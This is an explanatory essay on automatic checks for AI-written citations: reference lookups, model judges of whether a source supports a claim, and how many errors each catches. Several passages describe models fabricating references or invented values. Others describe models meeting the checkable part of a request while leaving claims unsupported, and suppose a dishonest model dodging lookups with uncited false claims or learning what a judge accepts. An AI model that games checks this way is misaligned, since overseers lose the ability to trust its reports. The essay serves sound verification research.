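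Extraction is riskiest when the page lacks the requested value. *Calling the AI bluff*, published by Earn Honest Dollar, tested this with pairs of web pages that differed in one row: one page had the value, and the other had only a decoy, such as an old price. Without a warning not to guess, GPT-5.6 Sol filled in the missing value on 30 of 36 pages. With the warning, it did so on six. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 to one. Earn Honest Dollar runs a marketplace for services that AI agents sell to each other. It tested each model only once, so the ranking of the models means little, but the effect of the warning is too large to be chance.

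An invented value would be particularly harmful in a checker, because the program would compare the claim with something that isn't in the source. The extracting model should therefore not see the claim, because the claimed number would be the obvious one to fill in.

### Letting a model judge support

Checking most claims means reading the source, because they are neither quotations nor numbers. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a *finite* sum of terms, with a link to a calculus textbook. A program can confirm that the link works, but recognizing that the book is relevant and the claim is wrong requires a person or language model that understands both the book and the claim. Six models labelled the test data for relevance and support, and they disagreed on 378 decisions. This often happened when a source was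 on the right topic but contradicted the claim.

Language models agree well with people when the task is narrow. Zhang and colleagues gave their model judge only the question, the claim and a short quotation. Two members of their own team labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa was 0.85 between the two people, and 0.86 and 0.81 between the judge and each of them.

With whole papers or web pages as evidence, the results are worse. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims from AI-written reports. The researchers and the model agreed on whether a claim was fully supported only 75% of the time, even after the study excluded one system whose claims the researchers found confusing. With that system included, 85% of the disagreements were cases where the model accepted a claim that a researcher did not. Such errors go unnoticed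 unless someone rechecks the claims the model accepted.

Different automatic checkers also flag different citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran three of them on the same 300 citations. Two, GPT-4o and a specialised program called AttrScore, gave the same verdict on 92%, but nearly all of that agreement was on citations they both accepted. The reported rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, and that only five were flagged by both.

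The choice of judge can therefore change a study's main result. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations from three models' answers to open biomedical questions, all with identifiers that resolved. One judging model rated 15.9% of the citations as not supporting the claim, and another rated 10.6% that way. The first judge also rated 46.7% as partly supportive and 37.4% as fully supportive.

Combining the methods probably helps. The model supplies a quotation, a program confirms that it appears in the source, and a judge compares it with the claim. The judge then reads a few sentences instead of a whole paper. It will reject some true claims whose evidence is elsewhere in the source, but a person can see why from the quotation alone.

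### How many errors a lookup removes

How much this matters depends on what share of the errors are fabricated references. Suppose a text has 100 claims, 60 of which have a reference. Three of the references are fabricated, 15% of the other 57 don't support their claim, and 10% of the 40 uncited claims are false. These figures are invented, but the 5% fabrication rate is close to that for models with search in HalluHard, and the 15% is close to the rate of unsupportive papers in *OpenBioRQ*.

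The text then has 3 + 8.55 + 4 = 15.55 errors on average. A lookup that catches 95% of the fabrications finds 2.85 of them, or 18%. In general, with *c* cited claims per hundred, *f* fabricated references, a share *s* of real references that fail to support their claim, a share *u* of false uncited claims and a recall of *r*:

share of errors found = *rf* ÷ (*f* + *s*(*c* − *f*) + *u*(100 − *c*))

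| Case | Fabricated references | Unsupported claims | False uncited claims | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text above | 3 | 8.6 | 4 | 18% |
| The model cites from memory and half its references are fabricated | 30 | 4.5 | 4 | 74% |
| The model searches well and one reference in 200 is fabricated | 0.3 | 9.0 | 4 | 2% |
| Every claim has a reference and 5% are fabricated | 5 | 14.3 | 0 | 25% |
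| As in the first row, but only 1% of real references and 1% of uncited claims are bad | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 72% |

The share is large when fabrication is common or other errors are rare. Fabrication was common in older models and still is in weak ones that cite without search. Other errors might be rare when an expert who knows the literature compiles a reference list but lets a model fill in the details.

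The result also depends on what counts as an error. If partial support also counts as an error, the unsupported share in *OpenBioRQ* rises from 15.9% to 62.6%. With that figure in the first row, the lookup finds only 7% of the errors.

Finding an error doesn't necessarily remove it. If the author replaces a fabricated reference with an irrelevant real paper, the text still has the same number of errors.

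Adding a support judge changes the result more than improving the lookup would. Suppose the judge flags 70% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. It then catches about six more errors, which raises the share of errors caught to 57%, but it also raises about five false flags. More than half of its flags are still right, because unsupported claims are much more common than fabrications. The judge can't catch the four false claims that cite nothing.

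### What people gain from automatic checks

The best argument for relying on such checks is their low price. A lookup costs a fraction of a cent, and support checking is also inexpensive. Judging ten HalluHard answers, which contained about 120 claims, took about $0.11 in web searches, plus the judging model's fees. The two students needed about ten hours for a similar set, or roughly five minutes per claim. For lookups, as the conference estimates showed, most of the expense comes from reviewing the flags.

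People without expertise can also check whether a reference exists. Judging whether the source supports a claim takes time and training, so it is harder to assign to whoever is available. The students had to understand the papers before they could judge the claims. They still agreed with each other almost as often on content as on references, so whether a source supports a claim isn't just a matter of opinion.

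A third advantage is that a lookup doesn't depend on the model's honesty. But the model still decides which claims get a reference, so a dishonest model could avoid the check by stating a false claim without one. A support judge also adds a second model, whose reliability matters too. Zhang and colleagues' judge was one of the 14 models it assessed, and they found no sign that it favoured its own answers. That is encouraging for ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show what would happen if the writing model had learned which arguments the judge accepts.

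It is less clear how much human time the checks save. Anyone who opens every source to see whether it supports the text will find the fabricated ones anyway, so the lookup only spares them the search for papers that don't exist. In the example above, it rules out three references and leaves 57, which would take nearly five hours to check at five minutes each. The lookup saves much more time for people who would otherwise have checked only whether the references were real. Editors and conference chairs often do only that, since they can't read every cited paper.

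### What the checks leave out

The main objection to lookups is that they address a small and shrinking share of errors, and the evidence mostly supports it. With search, reference errors fell from 37% to 12% of research failures for one model and from 46% to 24% for the other. In *OpenBioRQ*, two of the three models cited almost only real works, and the third mostly invented the registration numbers of clinical trials.

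Another experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that the trend will continue. They asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. The models often declined to answer when a paper or an artwork didn't exist, but tended to guess about real but little-known works, which would pass a lookup.

The lookup is still worth running as this share shrinks. The share is falling because models fabricate less, and a lookup is how people can tell whether that is still true of a new model, or of a familiar one working without search. The smaller share is, however, a reason not to treat a clean reference list as evidence that someone has checked the text.

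That mistake is easy to make, because readers often treat the mere presence of citations as proof, according to earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues. A tick beside each reference would presumably strengthen that impression, though nobody seems to have tested how such ticks affect readers. If GPT-5.2's research answers, produced with search switched on, had carried these ticks, about half of the ticked claims would have been unsupported. Even a careful reader couldn't judge the rest of an answer by its citations, because *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and giving an otherwise poorly grounded answer. A label such as "this work exists" would be accurate and less likely than "verified" to make readers think the claim is supported.

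It is harder to establish whether checks push errors to where nobody looks. Rewarding a model for passing a lookup may teach it to cite real but irrelevant papers, but the studies in this section didn't train models. They do show that models can meet the checkable part of a request without meeting the rest. Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98% of its claims, but its quotations were sufficient to support only 37% of the claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* summarises a study that may explain this. The study found that, in a model that retrieves documents, the decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A program that demands more citations might therefore get them without making the statements any better grounded.

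On the other hand, when search improved GPT-5.2's references, its unsupported claims stayed roughly level at 46% to 47% of all claims, and fell from 66% to 49% among claims with a sound reference. These look more like existing errors that search did not fix than new errors that replaced the faulty references.

Either way, a person can estimate how often a model's claims are unsupported by checking a random sample. If 15% of its cited claims are unsupported, a sample of 50 will usually give an estimate within ten percentage points of that. At five minutes a claim, this takes about four hours, whether the model has written a thousand claims or a million. The sample won't identify most individual errors, but it can show that a model's work in some field needs a full review. The claims should come from many documents, because errors in one document tend to have the same cause. They should also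 include some without references and some that passed every automatic check, since nobody would otherwise look at those.
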